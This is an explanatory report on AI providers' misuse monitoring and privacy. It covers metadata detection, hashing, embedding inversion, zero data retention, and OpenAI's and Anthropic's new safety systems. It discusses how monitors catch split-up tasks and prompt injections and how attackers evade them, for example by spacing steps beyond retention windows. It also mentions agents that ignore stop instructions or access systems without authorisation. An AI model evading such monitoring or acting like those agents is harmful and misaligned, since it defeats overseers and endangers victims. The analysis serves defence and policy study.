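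A single question about making a biological weapon may appear in the metadata as a short request sent at an ordinary hour from an account several years old. Everything that makes the request dangerous is in the text. Lowering the threshold for flagging requests wouldn't help, because thousands of harmless requests have the same time, length and price.

Longer misuse projects can also go undetected if their metadata looks like that of legitimate work. A security firm testing a client's network and a criminal breaking into one may both run an agent overnight and make thousands of tool calls. If the provider flags that pattern, it also flags much of the security industry's legitimate work, but ignoring the pattern means missing the criminal.

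Misuse in biology is hard to detect even when a detector reads the text. In a review of 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some had possible harmful uses, and the same work on a new compound may lead to a medicine or a poison. Anthropic concluded that classifiers can't reliably tell which outcome a researcher intends. It wants to offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to vetted users, and to decide who qualifies using information about their accounts and institutions. Data about the user can therefore clarify intent when the prompt doesn't, but the provider gets that data by checking identities rather than monitoring traffic.

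### What monitors that read the content achieve

For comparison, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures how well monitors detect misuse when they can read the conversation. Its October benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful task into steps that look innocent. In others, the agent follows a malicious instruction hidden in something it reads, such as an email (prompt injection). The paper tests 17 monitor configurations, each allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts.

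One model, used as the monitor, caught 94% of the split-up tasks and nearly all the injections when it read the whole history and judged the agent's latest action. When it instead judged the overall intent of the requested tasks, it caught 96% of the split-up tasks but did little better than guessing on injections, where the user has asked for nothing wrong. A monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78% of the split-up tasks.

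A metadata detector would probably do much worse on both kinds of misuse, because a split-up task can look like any long working session and an injection happens inside a legitimate customer's account. This comparison is rough, since nobody ran a metadata detector on these transcripts.

The monitors that read content also made mistakes that would matter in practice. On split-up tasks, even the best monitor raised its first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task in only half the cases. Most of the badly timed flags came too early. The researchers also made versions in which the agent refused as soon as it would otherwise have done something harmful. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these versions on most models. Pramod and colleagues warn against treating the high scores as proof that such monitors are ready to control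 real traffic. A single AI model wrote the agents' side of every transcript, and the main tests did not include attackers trying to fool the monitor.

### Why rare misuse produces so many false warnings

A detector can have a low error rate and still be wrong almost every time it raises a warning. For illustration, suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and people seriously misuse 100 of them. A metadata detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged account is a misused one:

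$$P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.00001}{0.9 \times 0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.009$$

The numerator is the share of all accounts that are both misused and flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged for any reason. The provider correctly flags 90 accounts and wrongly flags about 10,000, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. Banning every flagged account would harm over a hundred legitimate customers for each serious misuser it stopped.

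Now suppose an automated check reads the content of only the flagged accounts. It also catches 90% of misuse, wrongly flags 1% of legitimate accounts, and makes its mistakes independently of the metadata detector.

| Method | Accounts whose content software reads | True warnings | False warnings | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | None | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Metadata, then content | About 10,090 | 81 | About 100 | 45% |
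| Content check on everyone | 10 million | 90 | About 100,000 | 0.09% |

The combination is much better than either method alone, and the extra software reads the content of only one account in a thousand. However, the combination misses 19 of the 100 misusers, while each method alone misses 10.

This result, however, depends heavily on the assumption that the metadata detector and the content check make independent errors. A security firm may trigger the metadata detector because it runs automated jobs at night, and then trigger the content check because its prompts are about breaking into computers. If the content check wrongly flagged 20% of the legitimate accounts that reached it instead of 1%, the provider would have about 2,000 false warnings, and only 4% of all warnings would be correct.

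The 90% detection rate is also optimistic if serious misusers include people who send only one dangerous request. If 50 of the 100 misusers are like this, and metadata catches almost none of them, the two stages together find about 40 misusers. The content check can't recover the people metadata misses because it is only run on flagged accounts.

Anthropic uses a similar sequence to save computing power. In its *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more computing power. The first classifier can produce more false positives because it doesn't refuse anything itself. The design supports the arithmetic of two-stage screening, but both stages read content, so it doesn't show that metadata would make a good first stage.

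### Unfair flags

False warnings will probably affect some users more than others. Students on a university network may share an IP address with thousands of strangers, some of whom may be abusing the service. Someone who uses a virtual private network (VPN) to hide their location may appear to move between countries and may share an IP address with a reseller. *Living Off the LLM* (2025), a paper about hackers' use of language models, proposes alerts for "unusual access times or volumes". Such alerts could flag a parent who is awake with a sick baby or someone who can't sleep before a court hearing.

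An overall false positive rate can hide this. Suppose 2% of the 10 million accounts use a VPN and receive half of the 10,000 false warnings. Their false positive rate is then about 2.5%, roughly 50 times everyone else's. If the detector ran every day and its daily errors were independent, a false positive rate of 0.1% a day would flag about three in ten legitimate accounts at least once a year. In practice the detector would probably flag the same people repeatedly, which would affect fewer users but harm each of them much more.

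A better detector could avoid many of these mistakes. It can compare each account with its own past activity, so a nurse on permanent night shifts doesn't look unusual, and give a shared address little weight unless payment details and timing also match. The provider can also measure false positives separately for VPN users and large shared networks. These changes seem to mostly solve the problem for shared networks. They help less with privacy tools, because resellers and other users both use them to avoid being linked.

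Another reply is that a flag doesn't have to lead to a ban. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, for example, it can ask users to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that don't. Most legitimate customers would find this a nuisance. But for a journalist protecting a source, or someone hiding from a violent partner, it could remove the protection they wanted from the privacy tool.

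Defenders of metadata detection can also argue that reading everyone's conversations is more intrusive and also produces unfair flags, as when the monitors flagged agents that had already refused. That is a good reason to try metadata first, but the provider then reads the flagged users' conversations too, and some of those users may not be its customers. The requests that Chinese developers sent to Claude included names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people, many of whom did not know that Anthropic was receiving this information.

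## Matching hashes of prompts, files and accounts

Metadata can't identify an individual dangerous question, because the danger is in the wording. A provider that doesn't want to keep the wording could keep a hash of it instead and compare that with hashes of prompts and files it already knows to be harmful. The kind of hash and who can compute it determine how much misuse this detects and how well it hides the wording.

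### Exact copies

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a value of fixed length. Anyone can compute it, the same input always gives the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse the calculation. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The table shows the first 16 digits of the SHA-256 values for two sentences that differ only by a full stop.

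| Sentence | Start of its SHA-256 value |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d78094 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25c895bfa7 |

A provider can't tell from the two hashes that the sentences are almost identical, so comparing hashes would find only exact copies. The provider could remove punctuation and convert the text to lowercase before hashing, which would make these two match, but replacing a single word with a synonym would still prevent a match.

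Anthropic holds cryptographic hashes in memory for prompt caching, which reuses earlier work when a request repeats the same text. Its *API and data retention* treats this as compatible with zero data retention because the company stores no prompts or responses. A provider could also use exact hash matching to detect misuse, such as a jailbreak that people copy from a forum or a malicious file that several accounts upload.

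### Known abuse images

Hashing works well for detecting child sexual abuse images because offenders share the same pictures for years. Once a child protection organisation has examined a picture and listed its hash, any company with the list can recognise copies of it. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) keeps such a list and receives companies' reports. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and X told the European Commission that in 2021 and 2022 they mostly relied on MD5, a cryptographic hash, and Microsoft's PhotoDNA.

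PhotoDNA is a perceptual hash. It describes coarse visual features of an image, so resizing the image or saving it in another format changes the value only slightly. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, measure the difference between two images as the share of bits that differ:

$$\delta = \frac{d}{k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of bits in each hash and $d$ is the number of positions where the two hashes differ. The images match if $\delta$ is below a chosen threshold. In this invented example, the hashes have 16 bits and the threshold is 0.2, so up to three bits may differ.

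| Image | Hash | Bits that differ from the listed image | $\delta$ | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed image | 10110010 11001010 | | | |
| Resized copy | 10110110 11001000 | 2 | 0.125 | Yes |
| Unrelated photograph | 00111001 10010110 | 8 | 0.5 | No |

Unrelated images typically differ in about half their hash bits, but a few differ in far fewer by chance. Raising the threshold, the number of differing bits allowed in a match, therefore catches more of the heavily edited copies but also more innocent pictures. PDQ, Facebook's perceptual hash, has 256 bits. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) used a PDQ threshold of 0.325, or 83 bits, and had a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a company with 100 million uploads a day would wrongly flag about a million, so it would need a much lower threshold.

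Amazon chose a loose matching threshold when it scanned images and videos from the public web before training its AI models on them. A spokesperson said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) that the company wanted to avoid missing anything. In 2025 it reported 1,098,047 suspected items to NCMEC. After human review, Amazon confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671, so 99.6% of its warnings were wrong. The tool would have been wrong about a far smaller share of all the images it scanned. The loose threshold, rather than hashing itself, probably caused most of the errors, but Amazon learned how many reports were mistaken only through human review.

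Attackers can cause matching errors. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) describes efficient attacks on PhotoDNA and PDQ that alter an abuse image so that it no longer matches, or a harmless image so that it does. Someone could plant the altered harmless image on a victim to get their accounts closed. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends human verification where the stakes are high, because false matches can be accidental or deliberate.

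Perceptual hashes also reveal some of what a picture shows. NCMEC's Take It Down service is for people with sexual images of themselves taken when they were under 18. They hash the images on their own device and submit only the hashes. The service has assured users that nobody can recreate an image from its hash. Hawkes and colleagues trained an image generator on 1,000 celebrity portraits paired with their hashes, using a graphics card released in 2015. After 86 hours of training, it could produce faces from hashes alone, with recognisable hair, face shape and some of the background. All four perceptual hashes they tested leaked information in this way, including PDQ, which Take It Down uses. Portraits have similar layouts, which probably made the task easier than it would be with more varied photographs.

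Critics in Europe dispute whether scanning works well enough to justify its use. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer argues that the Commission's 2025 evaluation of message scanning revealed significant error rates, and notes that the Commission admitted the available data were insufficient to judge whether scanning is proportionate.

### Apple's withdrawn plan

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to find known abuse images among the photos people upload to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would compute a perceptual hash called NeuralHash for each photo, and a cryptographic protocol would compare it with a list of known images. Apple was meant to learn about matches and nothing about other photos.

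Critics objected that users couldn't check what was on the encrypted list. A government might press Apple or NCMEC to add other pictures to it, and researchers later showed that a scanning program could secretly perform a second task, such as facial recognition. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) found that attackers could force false matches in NeuralHash and easily evade detection, and that its hashes leaked some information about the images.

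Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. In a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child safety campaign that wanted the plan revived, Apple (2023) said it couldn't build the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users". Apple argued that scanning everyone's photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, and that users could not be sure nobody had reconfigured the tool to search for political or religious material. The Heat Initiative didn't answer these arguments in the published exchange, but its opening letter had praised the plan as proof that privacy and child safety could coexist.

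Two people later sued Apple for failing to limit the spread of abuse images on iCloud. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026). She held that no existing law requires companies to search for such material proactively and left the problem to lawmakers.

American companies must still report apparent abuse material that they do find, so OpenAI keeps flagged images for review even under zero data retention. Amazon's experience supports this exception, because a company that had deleted the image could not check for a false match before reporting a customer. Anthropic's broader exception lets it keep the text of any flagged chat despite a zero-retention arrangement.

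### Text that somebody has reworded

Misuse in text less often involves exact copies. A fraudster can ask for a convincing fake bank letter in many ways, and a language model can generate the variations. Best-of-N jailbreaking works by making small changes to a prompt's wording. Exact hash matching would miss any version that wasn't already on the list.

A similarity hash tolerates some editing. One common type, MinHash, starts by splitting a text into overlapping word sequences, such as pairs of neighbouring words. It applies a hash function to every pair and keeps only the smallest value. If two texts have the sets of pairs $A$ and $B$, the chance that their smallest values agree is the overlap of the sets:

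$$P\big[\min h(A) = \min h(B)\big] = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This works because every pair in the two texts is equally likely to have the smallest value, and their smallest values match when both texts contain that pair. Software repeats the process with, say, 200 different hash functions. The resulting 200 values are each text's signature, and the share that match between two signatures estimates the overlap.

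| Prompt | Pairs | Shared with the first | Overlap | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| write an email asking customers to confirm their password | 8 | | | |
| write an email asking customers to reset their password | 8 | 6 | 6/10 = 0.6 | 120 of 200 |
| draft a message telling clients they must verify their login | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 200 |

The second prompt differs from the first by one word, so two of the eight pairs no longer match. The third is much the same request as the first but shares no pairs with it. MinHash could therefore group thousands of prompts that a script filled in from one template but miss a careful rewording. A match also would not show what the email was for, since a security team might send the first prompt to prepare a training exercise.

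### Whether a signature can match meaning without revealing it

To connect the third prompt with the first, the provider needs a signature based on meaning. Signatures must be similar for texts that mean the same thing and different for texts that don't, or there would be constant false matches. But then anyone who has a signature and can compute new ones can try out possible meanings and see which comes closest. By this argument, a signature that finds reworded misuse would also reveal what everyone else's prompts are about.

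*Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!* (Turati, Kubicek and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument about similarity hashes in general. The researchers attacked FLoC, a Google advertising proposal that hashed each person's browsing history with a method called SimHash. SimHash assigns each website a fixed list of random-looking numbers, adds up the lists for the sites a person visited, and records only whether each total is positive. In their example, two histories that share two of three sites have the hashes 10011 and 10111, which differ in one digit. Using a public film dataset in place of real browsing histories, they reconstructed at least 10% of the history for 30% of users. They also used hashes from a system based on MinHash to narrow taxi routes in Porto to about a tenth of the city's area.

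Embeddings preserve much more meaning than these hashes, and researchers have become steadily better at turning embeddings back into text. The usual attack trains two models. The first produces an initial guess at the text, and the second repeatedly revises the guess by comparing its embedding with the stolen one. Morris and colleagues used this method to reach their 92% recovery rate in 2023.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried to recover text from the embeddings produced by commercial models. They used 800 texts of each kind, all between 60 and 80 characters long. For one OpenAI model, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions, 24.5% of general instructions and 9.8% of code snippets exactly, ignoring capitalization. Training the attack for that model took about 62 hours on five graphics cards.

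These rates are well below 92%, but they don't show that newer embeddings are safer, because the two studies used different texts and settings. The health figure may also overstate how much the embedding reveals, because health questions often follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of..." and the experiment had no control to show how much the attack could guess without the embedding. Still, a provider that kept embeddings instead of prompts would be keeping a good deal of the text.

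Adding random noise to embeddings is a common defence against attacks that recover the original text. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, used only noisy embeddings to train software that removes the noise before the attack starts. They scored the word overlap between the recovered and original texts from 0 to 1. On web text and questions, their method scored 0.77, compared with 0.58 for the older attack trained on noisy embeddings and 0.87 without noise. On toxic prompts, it scored 0.888, compared with 0.891 without noise. Noise at this level therefore gave almost no protection to the kind of text a misuse detector would look for. The attacker needs to know how strong the noise is, but can estimate it by submitting the same text repeatedly.

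*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a newer method, Zero2Text, that needs no training and no leaked examples of texts with their embeddings. The attacker must still be able to query the embedding model. Keeping the model private would make the attack much harder for a thief, but not for the provider, which could still query it.

A shorter signature would reveal less, and nobody could reconstruct a sentence from eight bits. But eight bits allow only 256 values, so among a billion prompts a day, about four million would share the value of any listed prompt. Turati and colleagues point out that larger hashes are more useful and also contain more sensitive information.

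A better reply to the argument is that the provider doesn't have to keep the signature. It could compute an embedding while the prompt is in memory, compare it with a list of known misuse, record whether it matched and delete the rest. Almost every record would then contain only "no match", which would limit most of the disclosure to the matches. However, a machine would still have read every prompt for its meaning, as a classifier would. The provider also couldn't search past prompts after learning of a new kind of misuse, which is one of the main reasons to keep signatures.

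### Guessing a hashed prompt

An attacker who steals hashed prompts can still discover what a prompt said by guessing it, even if the hash preserves no similarity. The attacker hashes likely prompts and looks for matches among the stolen hashes, which doesn't require reversing the function. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can test that many guesses a second.

Many prompts are easy to guess. An employer with 5,000 staff that obtained the hashes from its company account would need only five millionths of a second to test "Write a resignation letter for" followed by every employee's name. Files can be even riskier, because an organisation hunting for a whistleblower could hash a leaked document and find the account that uploaded it.

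Long, original text is much harder to guess. Twenty words, each drawn at random from a list of a thousand, allow $10^{60}$ combinations. Length doesn't protect a form letter with one blank, though, because an attacker who knows the form has to guess only the blank.

A keyed hash includes a secret key in the calculation, so a thief who has the hashes but not the key can't check whether a guessed prompt matches one. Trying every possible 128-bit key at a billion a second would take about $10^{22}$ years.

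However, the provider has the key and can test guesses as easily as before. A court could order it to do so. Keyed hashes would make it simple to answer the "reverse-prompt warrants" that Christakis expects. The provider would hash the wording in the warrant and list every account with a matching hash. It would no longer have the rest of the conversation, which might have shown that a user was writing a novel.

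Putting the key in separate hardware that caps how often anyone can use it gives only limited protection, because the cap must be high enough for ordinary traffic. A provider that hashes a billion prompts a day needs about 11,600 calculations a second, and an insider with the same allowance could test a billion guesses in a day. Destroying the key every month would stop anyone from testing guesses against old hashes, but the provider could then no longer match new prompts against them.

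### Hashed account identifiers

Hashing an account name, by contrast, links one person's requests without naming the person. OpenAI's safety identifier works this way. It is optional, but it has to stay the same so that OpenAI can connect requests made weeks apart. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* lets the developer send a session code instead, which links far fewer requests.

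OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier, which is hard on anyone it blocks by mistake. A block also works only if the developer stops the person from opening another account.

A plain hash hides an email address poorly. Criminals trade large lists of leaked addresses, and anyone with such a list could hash the addresses and identify many users within seconds. Two developers who hash the same address with the same function would also get the same hash, so OpenAI could in principle follow that person across both products. A developer can prevent both problems by sending a random code, or a keyed hash whose key it keeps to itself. But then OpenAI could not use these codes to recognize a user it has blocked in one product when that user appears in another.

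Under the GDPR, pseudonymised data remains personal for anyone who can reasonably connect it with a person, which clearly includes the developer. Whether it is also personal data for OpenAI is less certain. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data isn't automatically personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people, and OpenAI could argue that it receives only a code.

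That argument seems weak in most cases. OpenAI receives the prompts along with the identifier, and prompts often contain names. If the identifier is a plain hash of an email address, the address is easy to recover by guessing. The identifier also exists so that OpenAI can single out one user, and the GDPR's recitals mention singling out as a way of identifying someone. It is safer to assume that these identifiers are personal data in OpenAI's hands too. They are still worth using, because the GDPR recognises pseudonymisation as a safeguard, and a stolen list of keyed hashes doesn't by itself reveal who the users are.

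### Comparing lists without revealing them

Private set intersection lets two organisations find the entries that their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In one simple version, both organisations use the same hash function to turn each entry $x$ into a number $H(x)$. The first raises its numbers to a secret power $a$ and the second raises its own to a secret power $b$, using a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can practically work out the power from the result. They exchange the results, and each applies its own power to the other's numbers. Because

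$$\big(H(x)^a\big)^b = \big(H(x)^b\big)^a$$

an entry on both lists ends up as the same number, while the others look random.

Two AI companies could use this to compare the payment cards of accounts they had banned for reselling access. Each would learn which cards were on both lists and nothing about the others. Exchanging plain hashes would be much less private. Once someone knows the six digits that identify the issuer, a 16-digit card number has at most a billion valid possibilities, because the last digit is calculated from the others, and a computer could try them all in a second.

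Cryptographic matching adds less privacy between a user and an AI provider, because the provider has to read the prompt to answer it. It could let the provider check uploaded files against another organisation's list without seeing the list, and without that organisation seeing the files that don't match. Hawkes and colleagues recommend it for services such as Take It Down, so that people's hashes don't circulate in readable form.

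A company could still guess prompts by adding a million likely ones to its own list and learning which of them the other side holds, so the participants would have to limit the size of the lists or let an auditor inspect them. An auditor would also help because the protocol can't verify that a secret list contains only what its owner claims, which was the critics' main objection to Apple's plan. The simple version of the protocol finds only exact matches, and versions that tolerate a few differing bits need more computation.

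## Automated reading that passes on only a warning

A hash can only match a prompt to something already on the provider's list. A classifier can recognise a newly worded request for a fake bank letter, but it has to read the prompt. In some systems, software reads everything, but people at the provider receive only a safety signal, the short output of automated checking, such as a category of misuse and a severity. This can catch more misuse than checking metadata alone, and it exposes less to people than a full log would.

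### Zero data retention and its exceptions

The older version is zero data retention, in which software checks each exchange and the provider then discards the text. Anthropic still keeps its safety classifiers' results so that it can enforce its usage policy. If a law firm discussed a client's fraud trial, Anthropic would discard the prompts but could keep a classifier's fraud score.

Providers sometimes keep the text too. Anthropic may keep whatever the law requires, and its two-year limit for flagged chats also applies here. The company decides how readily its systems flag a chat, so customers can't tell how broad this exception is. In its August 2026 announcement, OpenAI names only the exception for suspected abuse images.

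Many ordinary features also fall outside zero retention. Anthropic's batch service stores jobs for 29 days, and uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them or they expire. When the model runs code, its container can hold data for up to 30 days, and newer versions of Claude's web search run code by default. A developer who adds web search may therefore take conversations outside zero retention unintentionally, because the system usually accepts the request anyway.

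Anthropic also caches the templates that developers write for structured answers, for up to 24 hours after their last use. Templates contain field names, and a name like "HIV_status" reveals a lot about the work. Anthropic tells customers who handle American health data to keep patient information out of the templates.

### Why Anthropic began keeping text for 30 days

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with a 30-day storage rule for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule is meant to catch attacks that are visible only across many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking.

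OpenAI describes the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from a student or a network administrator, but together they may indicate preparation for a break-in.

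Agents can divide an attack further. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic also cites stolen customer credentials as a reason for monitoring over time, because a thief's individual requests may look ordinary.

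Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some record. A provider could do this without keeping the text, by storing a risk score for each exchange and adding up the scores. That works if each request looks slightly suspicious, but in Houze's example both questions may score close to zero, so their total wouldn't indicate an attack. If the provider still has the text, its software can reinterpret the first question in light of the second.

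The monitoring benchmark by Pramod and colleagues gives this argument some support. A monitor that read an agent's whole history caught more split-up tasks than one that saw only the current message. But the steps of each task were all in one transcript, and connecting them would be harder if they were spread across conversations held weeks apart through different accounts.

Some of Anthropic's examples are easier to detect without the text than others. Metadata can expose a stolen key or a burst of requests, but it might show nothing unusual in an espionage campaign divided into ordinary programming jobs.

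Anthropic also hasn't shown why it needs 30 days. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the company argues for storing data for "a meaningful period of time." An attacker who knows the limit can wait longer than that between steps, though this slows the attack.

### Customers' objections and the changes that followed

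Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under the new rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, refused to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a regulated business that lets another firm store sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Rules may also limit who can see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. These businesses already had staff cleared and trained for such reviews. Help Net Security concludes that they objected to review by Anthropic's staff, not to review itself.

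In a risk report published in mid-August, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could do real damage to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but called it essential. OpenAI declined to follow, announcing on 19 August that it would keep offering zero retention for its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system to detect misuse across conversations. The Wall Street Journal interpreted this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

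A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. Anthropic confirmed this on 1 September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. This left only the checks on individual requests, which Anthropic had called insufficient a few weeks earlier. Anthropic limited the risk somewhat by offering this option for customers' own internal applications and reserving the right to withdraw it after misuse. The new system entered public beta in November.

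### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Private Safety Processing adds a second check to the one that already runs on every exchange. The text first goes into storage, which for customers with zero retention is on infrastructure they control. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the text on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.

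OpenAI's automated systems then read related interactions together. They look for people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. They also look for agents that exceed their instructions, for example by carrying on after a user has told them to stop.

When the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity, and the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI uses this information to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff still can't open the conversation. The customer can investigate using its own copy of the conversation and may choose to send OpenAI some of the text to appeal or to help with an investigation.

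OpenAI hasn't explained how its software reads text that its staff can't reach. Encryption protects stored text, but the software has to decrypt it to compare one conversation with another. Whoever runs the machine where this happens could in principle alter the software or copy the machine's memory. Customers would need to know who runs it and what stops them from doing either.

OpenAI promised to publish a technical white paper and begin the rollout in September. The paper does not appear to have come out by early December. In August, The Next Web reported that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers, but noted that outsiders could not check the central claim until the paper appeared. Gogia considers the design entirely feasible, because security companies have worked with derived signals for a generation, and expects verification to be the hard part.

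### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system also stores prompts and responses in the customer's own cloud account, such as Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company to store and transfer the data.

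Automated software then reads a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that break into systems their users never asked them to access. When it finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the case from its storage or through an API, opens the underlying conversations if necessary, and decides what to do. According to Anthropic's announcement, these flags go directly to the customer. The announcement doesn't mention a copy for Anthropic.

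The length of the window matters because if an attack lasts longer than the window, its early steps drop out of view. The DeepLearning.AI article gives the length as 30 days, the same as before, but Help Net Security found no stated length in Anthropic's announcement.

Anthropic calls this arrangement zero data retention too, and now uses "Legacy ZDR" for the older kind in its documentation. Under the older version, the provider discarded unflagged conversations, so no copy existed unless the customer had logged one. Under the new one, the customer's cloud holds a copy of every covered conversation. In Anthropic's words, "'not stored' means not stored by Anthropic". A thief can steal that copy, and a court can order the customer to produce it. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, someone suing the AI provider might also be able to obtain logs held by its customers, a possibility neither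 company has addressed.

The encryption keys also don't keep the monitoring software out. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes how such keys work for data that Anthropic stores. The customer creates the key in its own cloud account and lets Anthropic use it. If the customer disables the key, Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt the data within about an hour. Until then, Anthropic's systems can read the text. The key lets the customer end access and provides an independent log of when Anthropic used it.

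Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes an exception even to ending access. In rare cases, such as an investigation into severely harmful material, the company re-encrypts the text outside the customer's key and records this in a log the customer can see. Anthropic's general exception for flagged chats also appears under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement". That is hard to reconcile with a promise to keep no copies, so a bank considering the new system should ask whether the exception applies to it.

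### The arrangements at Amazon and Google

Many businesses use Claude through a cloud company. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the safeguards itself, and all the data stays in its environment. Anthropic also manages its own versions on both clouds, so different companies can be reading the text in products with similar names. When Pogorelec wrote on 25 November, support for Microsoft's Foundry platform was still to come.

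| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, run by Anthropic | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Amazon Bedrock | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Google-managed Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the text is** | Customer's infrastructure; encrypted storage at OpenAI is in development | Customer's cloud account | Customer's cloud account at Amazon | Customer's cloud account at Google |
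| **Who controls the keys** | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| **Whose systems read it** | OpenAI's | Anthropic's | Amazon's | Google's |
| **What the warning contains** | Category and severity for OpenAI; full alert for the customer | Safety Case without prompts or responses | Same | Same |
| **Who receives it** | OpenAI and the customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| **Standard rule for the most capable models** | Zero retention for eligible customers | Anthropic stores text for 30 days | Amazon stores text for 30 days | Google stores text for 30 days |
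| **Stage** | Preview with early customers, August 2026 | Public beta, November 2026 | Public beta, November 2026 | Public beta, November 2026 |

Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* also warns that zero retention may not be possible with some advanced features. If a developer lets the model check its answers against Google Search, Google stores the search queries for up to three days, and the developer can't turn off this storage. Google doesn't link the queries to a customer or user, but software writes them from the user's prompt, so they may contain a name or a diagnosis.

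### How trusted hardware could let outsiders check

Customers currently have to trust the provider's description of what its software does with their text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted in September that neither company had published an independent audit. A trusted execution environment could give customers some evidence to rely on instead. It is an isolated area of a processor that outsiders can check and whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read.

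The check is called attestation. When the environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of the loaded software and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The user's device verifies the signature and checks the hash against a published list of approved software. If the hash is on the list, the device encrypts its message so that only that environment can decrypt it. If the operator has changed a line of the program, the hash is different and the device sends nothing.

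*Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) outlines Private Processing, Meta's system for running AI features in WhatsApp. The user's phone first obtains an anonymous credential to show that it is running the real app. It contacts the server through another company's relay, which hides its IP address from Meta. The phone then checks the server's software against a ledger kept by a third party before it sends any messages. The server doesn't keep the messages after the session.

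Meta's server doesn't retain sessions, so it can't compare conversations over several weeks. To make that possible, a provider could keep the history encrypted and have the customer's key service release the key only to an environment running an approved version of the monitoring software. The software would read the history there and could send out only one label from a fixed list. Outsiders could then verify which program received the text and how much it could report. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement mentions hardware of this kind.

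*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents* (2026) applies attestation to safety checks. A guardrail is software that checks what an agent receives or produces. A developer may advertise one without using it. In the paper's design, the developer runs the agent and an open-source guardrail inside a trusted execution environment, which signs a proof that the guardrail ran before the response went out. A user can verify the proof without seeing the developer's private agent.

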